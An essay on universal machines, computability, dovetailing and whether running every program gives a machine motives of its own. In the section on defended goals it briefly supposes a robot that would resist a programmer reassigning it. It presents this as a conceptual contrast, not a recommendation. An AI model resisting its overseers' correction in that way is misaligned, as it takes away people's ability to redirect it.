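# Can a universal machine's exploration of computable objects be directed or stopped by programming?

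## Universal machines, programs and computable objects

A universal machine is a computer that can do the work of any other computer, given a description of that computer and its input. The English mathematician Alan Turing described the first one in *On Computable Numbers, With an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), as a step in a proof about logic, years before electronic computers existed. Laptops and phones are also universal machines, except that their memory is finite. Since a universal machine can run every possible program, it can in principle produce anything a program can produce, such as the digits of π, the prime numbers or a simulated weather system. Whether it would ever search for these things, and whether a program could direct or end the search, are separate questions that depend on a few exact definitions from the theory of computation.

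### A machine with four rules

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with an endless tape divided into squares, a head that stands over one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. At each step, the head writes a symbol or leaves the square as it is, then moves one square left or right, and the machine goes into its next state. The machine's program is a finite table of rules that determines these actions from the current state and the symbol under the head. Turing also mentioned "choice machines", which stop at certain points until an outside operator makes a choice, but he set them aside and studied machines in which the table and the tape determine every step.

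His first example prints 0 and 1 alternately:

| State | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | blank | 0 | right | q2 |
| q2 | blank | blank | right | q3 |
| q3 | blank | 1 | right | q4 |
| q4 | blank | blank | right | q1 |

The machine starts in state q1 on a blank tape. It writes 0, moves right and enters q2. In q2 it leaves the second square blank, moves right and enters q3. In q3 it writes 1 on the third square, moves right and enters q4. In q4 it leaves the fourth square blank, moves right and returns to q1, with the head over the fifth square and the tape reading 0, blank, 1, blank. It then repeats these four steps along the tape forever. Turing left every other square blank so that longer programs could use those squares for rough notes, which the machine may erase, while the digits of the answer stay in place.

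### Programs as numbers

Turing then turned the table into a number. Call the blank S0, the symbol 0 S1 and the symbol 1 S2. Write each state as the letter D followed by as many A's as its number, and each symbol as D followed by as many C's as its number. L, R and N stand for a move left, a move right and no move, and a semicolon ends each rule. The rule "in q1, on a blank, write 0, go right, enter q2" becomes DADDCRDAA; in this notation. Finally put a digit for each letter: 1 for A, 2 for C, 3 for D, 4 for L, 5 for R, 6 for N, and 7 for the semicolon. The first rule is now 3133253117, and the whole program is a number of 47 digits:

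31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317

Anyone who knows the code can recover the table from the digits. One can therefore go through the whole numbers in order and discard each one that does not decode into a table. This leaves a single list of every program that anyone could write. The little alternating program comes far down the list, at a number above 3 × 10⁴⁶.

Each number on the list belongs to only one program, but the same output appears many times. Adding a rule that is never used, such as one for reading a 0 in state q1, lengthens Turing's number by eleven digits without changing what the machine prints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives another program for the same sequence, which omits the blank squares and uses only two rules.

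### One machine that runs them all

A program encoded as a number can serve as data for another program. The universal machine, usually written U, depends on this. Turing divided U's tape into two regions. One holds the rules of the program to run, in the code just described. In the other, U keeps a running record of the tape symbols, head position and state of the machine it is simulating.

In each cycle, U goes to the latest entry in the record and picks out the state and the symbol under the head. It compares this pair, letter by letter, with the beginning of each rule until it finds a match. Then it copies the entry to the end of the record, making the changes that the matching rule calls for. For example, after three steps of the alternating program, the record shows a tape reading 0, blank, 1, with the head over the next blank square and the state q4. U tries the rules for q1, q2 and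 q3 without success, finds a match at q4, and writes a new entry in which the head has moved one square right and the state is q1. This all consists of finding, marking, comparing and copying letters, and Turing built each of these operations out of small tables like the one above. U therefore has its own finite table and its own number on the list.

Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, define a universal machine U as one for which U(e, x) is the output of program number e on input x. If program e runs for ever on x, so does U. They also state that a universal machine with several tapes is slower than the machine it imitates by no more than a logarithmic factor, so a run of a million steps becomes one of roughly twenty million, times a constant that depends on the program.

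### Programs that halt, programs that loop, and one nobody can classify

A program halts when it reaches a state in which it has no further step to take. What then stands on the tape is its output. (Turing's machines of 1936 made no provision for this, since he wanted them to print digits for ever; later definitions added a halting state.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia's adding machine is a program that plainly halts. It represents a number n by a row of n + 1 ones, so 3 and 4 appear on the tape as four ones, a gap, and five ones. The machine erases the first 1, moves right to the gap and fills it with a 1, then moves back and erases one more. This leaves eight ones, the code for 7. Adding 3 and 4 takes 12 steps, and adding any two numbers n and m takes 2n + 6, so one can say in advance that the program will halt and when.

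Suppose a program has two rules. In state q1, on a blank, the machine moves right and enters q2; in q2, on a blank, it moves left and enters q1. Two steps after starting on a blank tape, the head is back on the same square in the same state, and the tape has not changed. The state, head position and tape contents determine everything the machine does next, so these two steps are enough to prove that it will move back and forth between two squares forever.

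Most of the trouble comes from programs that may run forever without ever repeating themselves. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing Prove the Undecidability of the Halting Problem?*, describe one that searches for twin primes, which are pairs of primes two apart, like 17 and 19. It prints one more digit for each new pair it finds. If there are only finitely many such pairs, the program will print its last digit and then go on testing larger numbers forever without looping. A small change gives a version that can halt. Given an input x, it searches upward from x and halts at the first pair of twin primes. Given 110, for example, it halts at 137 and 139. If there are infinitely many twin primes, it halts on every input. Otherwise, it runs forever on every x beyond the last pair.

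It was still unknown in September 2026 which of these is the case, according to Chip.pl's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026). But mathematicians do know that some very similar programs halt. If the search accepts any two primes at most 246 apart, a 2014 result guarantees that it halts on every input. In 2026 the mathematician Stadlmann lowered that figure to 240, the company Axiom Math to 212, and OpenAI, with its model GPT-6 Astra, to 186. So the search is known to halt on every input when the constant is 186, but not when it is 2, though the two programs are otherwise identical. It was also unknown whether a program looking for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the primes, would halt, until a proof on 20 November 2026, reported in the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), showed that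 it never would.

A program is total if it halts on every input and partial if it runs forever on some input. The adding machine is total on pairs of numbers and the shuttling program is partial. It is not known whether the twin-prime search is total or partial. The question of whether a program halts is undecidable, which means that no single program can answer it correctly for all programs.

### Computable objects

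A function on the whole numbers is computable if some total program returns the right value for every input. Addition is an example. A partial program computes a function that has no value at the inputs on which the program never halts.

A sequence is computable if some program, given n, returns its nth term. Equivalently, some program prints the terms in order without end, as the alternating program does. A real number is computable if some program, given n, returns an approximation within 1/2ⁿ of it. The numbers π and e are computable, as is every real root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients.

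Turing defined computable numbers by programs that produce their digits, but his successors used programs that produce approximations. Hamkins and Nenu show why. Suppose two programs deliver, one by one, the digits of numbers that begin 0.222… and 0.777…. While this pattern continues, a program that adds the numbers cannot safely print even the first digit of the sum, because a carry from far to the right would make the sum begin 1.000… instead of 0.999…. Approximations avoid this difficulty, and exactly the same numbers are computable under both definitions.

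A universal machine never completes any of these infinite objects on its tape. It can "reach" an object such as π only in the sense that a finite program produces any given piece of it after a finite time.

### The Church–Turing thesis

In the same year as Turing, and independently of him, the American logicians Alonzo Church and Emil Post each defined what a rule-following procedure can calculate. Post's definition is almost identical to Turing's and Church's looks very different, but all three define the same class of functions. The Church–Turing thesis states that if a person could calculate a function by following fixed rules, with unlimited paper and time and no need for insight, then some Turing machine can calculate it.

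Nobody can prove this thesis mathematically, because "following fixed rules" is an everyday notion with no mathematical definition until somebody proposes one. Turing supported it by comparing a person computing a number with a machine. The person works with symbols on paper and has a limited memory, and a machine with finitely many states and a tape can carry out the same operations. He also showed that large classes of familiar numbers are computable. Together with the agreement between the three definitions, these arguments make a strong case, and most computer scientists accept the thesis.

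The claim concerns only which functions rules can calculate, not how a machine calculates them, so two machines may compute the same function by very different methods. It also sets no limit on the resources a computation may use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some computable functions may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide.

The thesis is also not about minds. Turing compared the machine with a man in the process of computing, which leaves open whether understanding or wanting something also consists in computing. What physical machines can compute is a separate question too. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that no computer we could ever build would calculate a function that Turing machines can't, provided the Turing machine is a reasonable model of a modern computer. That condition is a claim about hardware and needs its own evidence.

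### What has no program

Programs are countable, meaning that all of them fit into one numbered list. Georg Cantor showed in the nineteenth century that the real numbers do not fit into any such list. Given any list of infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, we can build a new sequence by taking the first digit of the first sequence, the second digit of the second, and so on, and changing each one. The new sequence differs from every sequence on the list in at least one place, so the list was incomplete. The same argument applies to the list of sequences that programs print, so there is a sequence that no program prints.

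The computable numbers are very sparse among the reals. We can cover the first one on the list between 0 and 1 with an interval of length 1/2000, the next with one of length 1/4000, the next with one of length 1/8000, and so on. Together these intervals cover at most a thousandth of the line from 0 to 1, and we can make that total as small as we like by starting with a smaller interval. A number picked at random between 0 and 1 therefore has no program, with probability 1.

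The new sequence is not computable, even though changing the digits on the diagonal looks like a mechanical recipe. Turing saw that the list of programs includes some that stop printing digits at some point, and that no program can identify all of these. A machine following the recipe would eventually wait forever for a digit that never comes. The new sequence is still definite, and Turing's paper contains an example of a number that can be defined exactly but that no machine can compute.

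### Capacity, activity and motive

So "every computable object" includes nearly all the numbers mathematicians have named, but almost none of the real numbers. This describes a universal machine's capacity, or what it can do. The machine's table determines that capacity, which is the same whether or not the machine is running.

A machine's activity is what it does while running, and it depends on what is on the tape. If U is given the number of the adding program with the inputs 3 and 4, it computes 7 and halts. If it is given the number of the alternating program, it prints alternating 0s and 1s until someone turns it off. U does not explore in either case, if exploring means running many programs, or all of them, to see what they produce. It runs only the program it is given, so a universal machine could be used only for addition and never run any other program on the list.

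Whether the machine has a motive is a separate question. A motive would be something in the machine that gives it a reason to run one program rather than another, or to continue when it could stop. We cannot tell from the machine's activity whether it has one. The twin-prime search looks persistent from outside, but each step follows from a rule and a symbol, just as it does when the two-rule program moves the head back and forth between two blank squares.

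## Why a universal machine has no motive of its own

A universal machine is defined by what it does when its tape contains a program. The definition doesn't specify what it does with a blank tape, where it has no program to run.

Universal machines can behave quite differently on a blank tape. Take a universal machine U that halts at once on a blank tape, and suppose that every tape holding a program begins with a special mark. A second machine, V, first checks for the mark. If V finds it, V does whatever U would do. If the square is blank, V prints the prime numbers forever. V is also universal because it agrees with U on every program and every input. V could be built to do anything else a program can do instead of printing primes, so universality doesn't determine whether a machine halts, searches or does something else on a blank tape.

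One could choose a code in which the blank tape is a program, say number 0. Universality would then determine what the machine does on a blank tape, but only after somebody had chosen which program gets that number. Ordinary computers are similar. A laptop waiting for a keystroke is running an operating system, which its start-up code loaded when the power came on. The manufacturer could have installed start-up code that looked for primes instead.

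### Turing's obedient adult

In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Turing described a person in the position of U. He suggested that much of an infant's cortex is an "unorganised machine", whose function depends on later training. If training turned it into a universal machine, the resulting adult would carry out any order in a suitable language, however complicated or ridiculous, and would have no common sense. After carrying out all his orders, he would sink "into a comatose state", or perhaps follow a standing order, such as eating. Turing remarked that people rather like this exist, though most behave very differently.

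A standing order is an instruction the machine follows when it has no other task, such as V's instruction to print primes. It is otherwise a program like any other.

Turing called converting a brain or machine into a universal machine "the extremest form of discipline". He thought some discipline of this kind was necessary to communicate properly with the machine, but that intelligence also required initiative, which he defined only as whatever intelligence needs besides discipline. He saw the task as finding out what this is in people and copying it. His definition therefore labels what is missing more than it explains it, although he did give searches of the form "find a number n such that…" as typical problems that require initiative.

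Turing saw two ways to add initiative to a machine, and he wanted people to try both. An engineer could graft it onto an already disciplined computer by programming the computer for every kind of job, economical or not, and letting it make more and more of the choices. Eventually its behaviour might follow from a few general principles, and nobody would need to intervene. Alternatively, a teacher could train an unorganised machine for discipline and initiative at the same time. Grafting changes only the program in the computer's store, so the computer remains exactly as universal as before.

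### The P-type machine

Turing also tried out some training on paper, using a P-type machine whose table of rules has most of its entries missing. When the machine reaches a situation for which the table has no action, it picks one at random, enters it in the table tentatively and acts on it. Besides its senses, the machine has two inputs, a pain signal that cancels all the tentative entries and a pleasure signal that makes them permanent.

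Suppose the entries for situations 5 and 11 are missing. The machine picks action A in situation 5, then action B in situation 11. If the teacher sends pain, both entries disappear and the machine will choose again next time, even if only B was wrong. If the teacher sends pleasure, the machine will do A in situation 5 and B in situation 11 from then on.

Turing organised one of these machines into a universal machine. He gave it an external memory with a main store of 2³² binary digits and a small circular store of 64 squares, half of which held the address of one digit in the main store. He first ran the machine for thousands of moments under continuous pain, which prevents any tentative entry from lasting. During this run he varied its sense inputs and recorded its visible actions, and from this record he worked out how to tell which situation the machine was in. He then decided what the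 finished table should be, let the machine wander, and applied pain after each wrong choice and pleasure after each right one.

Turing found the method a little disappointing, because nobody teaches a child like that, and more natural lessons took too much work by hand. The pleasure and pain signals had produced a universal machine, the equivalent of an obedient adult. Under Turing's rules, these signals can change only missing or tentative entries in the machine's table, so once the table is complete and permanent, they have no effect and the machine does not seek pleasure.

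### Lovelace's objection

The idea that machines only carry out orders is older than electronic computers. In the 1840s, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer Charles Babbage designed but never completed, "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever we know how to order it to perform. Turing quoted her in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) and gave several replies.

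One reply to Lovelace uses universality. She had no evidence that Babbage's Analytical Engine could originate anything, but that did not show that it couldn't. If some machine with a finite number of distinct states can think for itself, then the Analytical Engine, being universal, could have imitated it, given enough storage and speed and a suitable program. This is correct, but it depends on there being such a machine to imitate, and it puts the originality in the program, so an Analytical Engine without that program still fits Lovelace's description.

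Turing also considered the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise. He wrote that machines often surprised him, usually because he had been hasty in working out what they would do. He thought people overlooked this because they assumed that a mind immediately sees all the consequences of any fact it learns. He expected critics to answer that the surprise came from the observer's own creative act. That answer would be reasonable here, since surprise is evidence that the observer failed to work something out, not that the machine has a motive of its own.

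Turing's comparison with an atomic pile is more relevant. Someone can inject an idea into a machine, which responds and then falls quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. Similarly, in a pile below the critical size, the disturbance from each incoming neutron dies out. In a larger pile, the disturbance grows until the pile destroys itself. Turing thought that most human minds were subcritical, producing on average less than one idea for each idea they received, and he asked whether a machine could be supercritical. If each idea leads to 0.8 further ideas on average, one idea from outside yields five in all, including itself, and then the process stops. At 1.2, the process can continue without limit. But even a supercritical machine needs a first idea and a program that makes it respond to ideas with more ideas. Turing did not consider the comparison a convincing argument.

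I think his strongest reply to Lovelace is about teaching.

A teacher often knows very little about what goes on inside a pupil, whether child or machine. A machine that learns to do something its teacher could not have spelled out is doing more than anyone knew how to order it to do. The theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 are later evidence that machines can do this. This evidence concerns originality, though, and a machine can produce something original when ordered to without having any reason of its own to begin.

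### Three meanings of "built-in motivation"

Building a motive into a machine may mean giving it a default program, a reward signal, or a goal that it defends against interference. A machine can have any one of these without the others.

A default program is a standing order. For example, *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes an experiment in which agents built on language models were given no task. The agents showed patterns of behaviour that were consistent across models and runs, which suggests that the models bring tendencies of their own to an idle period. But the agents kept going because the researchers had programmed them to run in a continuous cycle, with a persistent memory and feedback from their own earlier output.

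A reward signal changes what a machine is likely to do later. In his 1950 paper, Turing described a machine built so that a punishment makes the events shortly before it less likely to recur, and a reward makes the events leading up to it more likely to recur. He pointed out that these definitions of punishment and reward "do not presuppose any feelings". He also saw that each signal carries at most one binary digit of information. The alternating program's number has 47 digits, each from 1 to 7, which allows about 2¹³² possibilities. A teacher who could communicate only through rewards and punishments would need about 132 of them to specify that number, even with a perfectly efficient pupil. Turing therefore wanted a separate, "unemotional" channel for giving orders.

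Weng (2020), in *Conscious Intelligence Requires Lifelong Autonomous Programming For General Purposes*, lists motivation among eight conditions he considers necessary for consciousness, and holds that a universal machine's ability to emulate any valid program does not make it conscious. In his view, a conscious learner must develop its motivation from intrinsic motives such as avoiding pain, seeking pleasure and sensitivity to novelty. A face-recognition system has no motive to do anything except recognise faces. Weng asserts the link between motivation and consciousness more than he argues for it, but one can reject that link and still agree that the ability to run any program does not give a machine a motive.

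A defended goal is different from a default program, as the essayist Scott Alexander's thought experiment *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* shows. The robot moves forward, sweeps its camera, and fires a laser at anything that registers as sufficiently blue. Anyone watching would say that its goal is to rid the world of blue objects. But if a grey projector produces a blue hologram, the robot fires at the hologram, with no effect, and ignores the projector. If someone puts a colour-inverting lens over its camera, it fires at yellow objects instead. It does not try to stop anyone from fitting the lens, or to correct for it afterwards.

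Alexander adds a module with human-level intelligence that can understand holograms and lenses but has no access to the robot's code. The robot keeps firing at the hologram because the firing program doesn't use the module's knowledge. He concludes that the robot carries out a behaviour rather than pursuing a goal. The goal of destroying blue objects belonged to its designer.

A robot that defended this goal would need a program that compared the likely results of its actions and chose the action that left the fewest blue objects. It might then destroy the projector, remove the lens, or resist a programmer who tried to give it other work. A thermostat is an intermediate case. It corrects for some disturbances, such as an open window, but does nothing to stop anyone from turning the dial from 20 degrees to 15.

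Even a program that compares results may leave its goal unclear. In the discussion below *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Wei Dai imagined a version of the robot that represents the world as a flat grid of coloured cells and has the goal of reducing the number of blue ones. The real world is not such a grid, so it is hard to say what that goal means there. If the goal concerns only the robot's representation, tampering with its own camera might achieve it as well as firing the laser.

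A universal machine can run any of these programs. Its universality favours none of them.

### Programs that copy themselves

The main counterevidence is an experiment in which something like a purpose appeared although nobody had set a goal. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google began with a "soup" of 131,072 strings, each 64 random bytes long. A few of the 256 possible byte values are instructions in BFF, a very small programming language. These instructions move a position marker, alter or copy a byte, or form loops. The other values do nothing.

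The computer picks two strings at random from a pool called the soup, joins them end to end and runs the result as a single program, up to a limit on the number of steps. The program can overwrite any part of itself, so code from one string can change the other. The computer then separates the halves, returns them to the soup and picks another pair. It doesn't score or reward any string. Even so, in about 40 per cent of runs, strings that copied themselves took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. In an interview with MIT's Poggio Lab, Agüera y Arcas said he had expected random mutation to be necessary and was surprised when self-copying strings appeared without it.

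Once a copier exists, it spreads by overwriting the string it is paired with, so one copier becomes two, and those two can become four. The soup holds 131,072 (2¹⁷) strings, so seventeen doublings would fill it if every copier always met a string it could overwrite.

The first copier is harder to account for, and members of the same Google team have since revised their explanation. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that runs a string against random partners for five generations and checks how much of it survives. This allowed them to find the first copier directly, without waiting for a takeover. They then compared the original soup with methods in which strings never interact:

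| How new strings arise | Average number tested before the first copier |
|---|---|
| Pairs run together, as in the soup | 5,000,000 |
| Fresh random strings, all bytes equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Fresh random strings, about half instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |
| Mutation of 1 byte in 100, all bytes equally likely | 440,000,000 |
| Mutation of 1 byte in 100, using the mix that includes 64 | 990,000 |

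The byte 64 helps because it can set the reading and writing positions exactly one string apart, ready for copying. With a well-chosen mix of bytes, blind chance finds copiers faster than interaction does. It is slower than interaction when all bytes are equally likely, and much slower under gradual mutation, so the result depends heavily on the mix the researchers choose. Interaction is still necessary for a takeover, because a string must meet another to overwrite it. When Knierim and colleagues prevented the soup from combining copied pieces into longer ones, copiers still appeared but did not take over.

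Universality does not guarantee copiers either. The 2024 experiment also tried SUBLEQ, a universal language with only one instruction, and no copiers arose. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) proves a stronger result about cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all change together according to the states of their neighbours. The paper describes an automaton in which many Turing-machine heads move along a row of cells. Each head marks the cells it has visited, and halts if it meets another head's mark or gets too close to another head. A single head can still perform any computation in its own territory, so the automaton is universal. But no information passes between heads, and the paper proves that no active pattern can multiply without limit. It also proves that automata able to simulate every other automaton of the same dimension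 do allow self-copying patterns, but this shows only that such patterns exist, not that one will appear unprompted.

Agüera y Arcas thinks the copiers have a purpose. In the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?*, he argues that something with the purpose of propagating itself will persist where something without a purpose won't, so selection favours purpose from the beginning. This explains why a soup fills with copiers, and it shows that a self-promoting program can exist without anyone writing it. It is weaker evidence of a motive, because no copier receives a reward signal and copying requires no comparison of outcomes. A typical copier moves bytes regardless of what its partner contains, much as the blue-minimising robot fires at holograms.

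Copying is the closest thing to a default program. It arose by chance and spread because of its effects. If any behaviour that persists through its effects counts as a motive, then the copiers have one. That motive would belong to those particular strings, since the same computer running the same language had none a few million interactions earlier. The copiers also depend on a loop the researchers wrote, which keeps choosing two strings and running them, whatever they contain, and the copying stops when that loop stops.

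## Making the machine run every program

The loop in the Google experiment repeatedly picks two strings and runs them. A loop about as short can make a universal machine run every program, but the obvious way to write it fails.

Suppose the machine works through the numbered list of programs, running each one until it halts. Program 1 might add 3 and 4 and halt after 12 steps, but if program 2 prints 0s and 1s forever, the machine never gets to program 3. Running the first step of every program, then the second step of every program, also fails, because the list has no end and the first round never finishes.

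### A few steps each

Dovetailing, which means running many programs in turn, a few steps each, avoids both problems. At stage n, the machine starts program n and runs one step of each of programs 1 to n:

| Stage | Steps the machine runs | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | step 1 of program 1 | 1 |
| 2 | step 2 of program 1, step 1 of program 2 | 3 |
| 3 | step 3 of program 1, step 2 of program 2, step 1 of program 3 | 6 |
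| 4 | step 4 of program 1, step 3 of program 2, step 2 of program 3, step 1 of program 4 | 10 |

Stage n adds n steps, so after n stages the machine has run 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 steps. Program k starts at stage k and gets one step at every stage from then on, so its jth step comes at stage k + j − 1. Program 1,000, for example, gets its 1,000th step at stage 1,999. By the end of that stage the machine has run 1,999 × 2,000 / 2 = 1,999,000 steps. These totals assume that no program has halted. When a program halts, the machine keeps its output and skips that program from then on. A program that never halts uses one step per stage, which slows the others but doesn't block them.

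Many programs need an input, and each has infinitely many inputs to try. The machine can put all pairs of a program and an input into a single list, ordered by the sum of their two numbers, starting with program 1 with input 1, program 1 with input 2, and program 2 with input 1. It then dovetails on the pairs. Program 100 with input 100 is the 19,801st pair and gets its 100th step at stage 19,900, after the machine has run about 198 million steps. Without inputs, program 100 would have reached its 100th step within 19,900 steps.

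### Why programs that never halt must stay on the list

If every program on the list halted, the machine could run them one after another without dovetailing. But no programming language in which every program halts can compute every total computable function, that is, every computable function defined for all inputs. Bruno Marchal, a researcher at the University of Brussels, explains why in *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations* (2004). He starts with FORTRAN, an early universal programming language, and supposes there is a restricted version, T-Fortran, whose grammar allows only programs that halt on every input but which can still compute all of these functions.

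Let P1, P2, P3 and so on be the T-Fortran programs in order, and let Pn(n) be the output of program n when its input is n. Let the function g be g(n) = Pn(n) + 1. If P1 returns its input unchanged, P2 squares its input and P3 always returns 7, then g(1) = 2, g(2) = 5 and g(3) = 8.

The function g is computable, because g(n) can be found by finding program n on the list, running it on n, waiting for it to halt, and adding 1 to its output. Every T-Fortran program halts, so g is also total, and some T-Fortran program must compute it. Call this program Pk. Then Pk(k) = g(k), but by definition g(k) = Pk(k) + 1, so Pk(k) would equal itself plus one. That is impossible, so T-Fortran cannot exist. Adding g to the language wouldn't help, because the new list would have its own g, which would again be missing.

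The contradiction does not arise in FORTRAN itself. One can list all FORTRAN programs and write g in FORTRAN, so g appears on the list as some program k. To compute g(k), the machine must first run program k on input k. But program k computes g, so the machine must compute g(k) again, and it never stops. The equation g(k) = g(k) + 1 is absurd only if g(k) is a number, and the machine never produces one. According to Marchal, the logician Stephen Kleene coined the name "Church's thesis" after convincing himself that this kind of argument could not refute it.

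No program can go through the FORTRAN programs and keep only the total ones. If one could, the programs it kept would make up exactly the list that T-Fortran was supposed to provide, and the contradiction would return. Languages that guarantee halting do exist, but each leaves out some total functions. A machine that is to run every total program must therefore run partial programs as well, with no general way of telling them apart, so it has to dovetail.

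### Able to run everything, or running everything

The universal machine U can imitate another machine only after it is given a program and an input. Marchal distinguishes a machine that can emulate all machines in this way from one that actually does. He calls a machine that does so by dovetailing the universal dovetailer. It generates all the FORTRAN programs and runs each one on every input, a little at a time. Marchal uses it in an argument about mind and physics, but the procedure does not depend on that argument.

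In a mailing list reply, *Re: Numbers, Machine and Father Ted*, Marchal (2006) explains that the dovetailer can't generate all the programs before running them, because the generating would never end. His version zigzags up and down the list, adding new programs as it goes, instead of returning to program 1 at each stage. The exact order doesn't matter as long as every program with steps left to run gets its next turn after a finite wait.

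The universal dovetailer takes no input, so nobody can give it 3 and 4 and get 7 back, as they can with the universal machine U. It is a program for U to run, with a number on the list like any other program, so it eventually starts running a copy of itself. That copy starts another, and so on, with each copy running more slowly than the one before. The original must run about 500 billion steps before the first copy can take a million, and more than 10²³ before the second copy can take a million.

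### All computable universes

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, applied the same idea to whole universes in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (1997). He imagines a "Great Programmer" who writes one short program that runs every computable universe. Each program on the list outputs a string of 0s, 1s and commas, and each stretch between commas describes the state of a universe at one moment. The stretch before the first comma describes its big bang. Our universe is on the list only if its time passes in discrete steps and a finite number of bits can describe each of its states. Schmidhuber assumes this without trying to prove it.

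He uses a different schedule. Program 1 runs on every second step, program 2 on every second remaining step, and so on, so that program k gets one step in every 2ᵏ. Each program's share of the steps stays the same no matter how many others have started. Program 1 gets its millionth step after about 2 million steps in all, compared with about 500 billion under the stage-by-stage schedule. But programs further down the list start much later. Program 20 gets its first step at step 524,288 instead of step 210.

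Schmidhuber also pointed out that computing all universes takes less information than computing almost any single one, where information is measured by the length of the shortest program that does the job. There are 3ⁿ strings of n symbols but fewer than 3ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs with fewer than n − c symbols, so fewer than one string in 3ᶜ has a program more than c symbols shorter than itself. For c = 10, that is fewer than one string in 59,049. A typical history a million symbols long therefore needs a program of about a million symbols, while a program of a few lines can run through all the histories, although running them all takes far more time. A very regular universe, as ours seems to be, may also have a short program.

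In a 2012 talk, Schmidhuber showed a ten-line version of the program. *In the beginning was the code* (Schmidhuber, 2013), a transcript of the talk, includes a simplified form. In round i, the machine runs every program of up to i bits from the beginning, for at most 2^(i − l) steps, where l is the program's length in bits. In round 10, a 10-bit program gets up to one step and a 3-bit program gets up to 128. In round 11, each gets twice as many. This is a variant of Levin search, a problem-solving method, but without a problem to solve. It computes each universe as fast as that universe's fastest program, apart from a constant factor that doesn't depend on the universe's size.

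### All possible minds

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, proposed a similar list of minds in *The Universe of Minds* (2014). He treats a mind as a program, and so as a whole number. His procedure starts with a number, such as 42, and checks whether it encodes a mind. If it does, the procedure adds it to the list. Either way, it then checks the next number. The list would be infinite, because one can copy a mind whose favourite number is N and change its favourite number to N + 1.

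The difficulty is in checking the programs. No program can correctly decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. This is Rice's theorem, which Yampolskiy cites. He suggests putting an arbitrary time limit on the check, which guarantees that it ends but means it can be wrong. His paper describes a series of minds identical except for a delay after each step, of one nanosecond in the first, two in the second, and so on. If the check consists of watching a program run, any fixed limit will reject all but finitely many of these minds, because the rest won't have had time to do anything.

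Dovetailing the checks would work better than cutting them off. If some finite stretch of behaviour is enough to show that a program is a mind, the machine will eventually find that stretch for every mind and add it to the list. It still could not rule out all the programs that are not minds, since a program that has not yet behaved like a mind might just be slow. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as a mind, and Yampolskiy acknowledges there is no universal definition.

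Such a list would include minds with all sorts of goals. Yampolskiy thinks it would also include minds with no final goals, which would not be very motivated to accomplish anything. The listing procedure treats them all alike and doesn't run any of them. Yampolskiy does not count a string of digits as a mind until a machine runs it.

### What turns up in the run

Every finite stretch of every computation appears in the universal dovetailer's run. For any program, input and number of steps, one can work out the stage by which the dovetailer will have run that many steps of the program on that input. The run includes the 7 that the adding machine gives for 3 and 4, the thousandth digit of π, and every stage of every search for twin primes. Each of these results appears infinitely often, because one can add unused rules to a program without changing what it does.

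Running every program doesn't show which outputs matter. The run includes programs that add 3 and 4 to get 7, but also programs that return 8 for the same input and programs that print 7 whatever the input. To learn the sum of 3 and 4 from the run, someone would already have to know which program adds. If the run contains a proof of some theorem, it also contains many strings that look like proofs that the theorem is false. A separate program could check the proofs, but somebody would have to choose what it should check for.

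The same problem arises with universes. *Introducing the Computable Universe* (2012) notes that if our universe is computable, running every program would generate it along with every other computable universe, leaving the question of how to tell ours apart. Schmidhuber accepts that his Great Programmer need not be very smart and might not recognise life in the universes he runs.

In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, Marcus Hutter (2009), a computer scientist then at the Australian National University, makes the problem more exact with a much simpler way of producing everything. He writes the whole numbers in binary, one after another, to form the endless string 1 10 11 100 101 and so on. Every finite string of 0s and 1s that begins with 1 is one of these numbers, so the endless string contains a description of any universe with a finite history. One can find the string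 110101 by counting to the 53rd number, but 53 in binary is 110101, so the directions are the string itself. Some strings also appear earlier, across the boundaries between numbers, but for most long strings no directions are much shorter than the string. Hutter concludes that such a sequence is a perfect map, but "useless unless you know where you are".

A run of all programs is more useful than Hutter's string, because the directions can be much shorter. To find a regular universe in the run, one needs only the number of a short program that generates it. But as Hutter points out, finding that program is as hard as finding an ordinary theory of the universe, so the run saves no work. Schmidhuber similarly defines the information in a universe as the length of the shortest program that computes it and nothing else. In *Re: Turing vs math* (1999), he gives the example of a program that computes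 π. If the binary digits of π contain every finite string, as many mathematicians believe but nobody had proved when he wrote, they contain the beginning of every universe. Picking out one of them would still take extra information, which he thinks one must count.

The run also has no last step. At stage n, only n programs have started, and infinitely many have not. If the machine gave every whole number a turn, including those that encode no program, it would take about 5 × 10⁹² turns to reach Turing's alternating program, whose number has 47 digits. A more compact code would let that program start sooner, but infinitely many others would still remain. For the sake of argument, Marchal supposes a universe that keeps expanding and is robust enough for a physical dovetailer to run forever.

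### Numbers that no program singles out

Marchal wrote that a dovetailer generates all the real numbers, by generating every finite string of digits that can begin one. Schmidhuber (1999), in *Re: delayed reply*, objected that each of these strings also begins some computable number, such as a fraction. Only countably many of the uncountably many real numbers are computable, so "most reals are beyond dovetailing". He later called Marchal's claim nonsense, since he could count everything the dovetailer produced.

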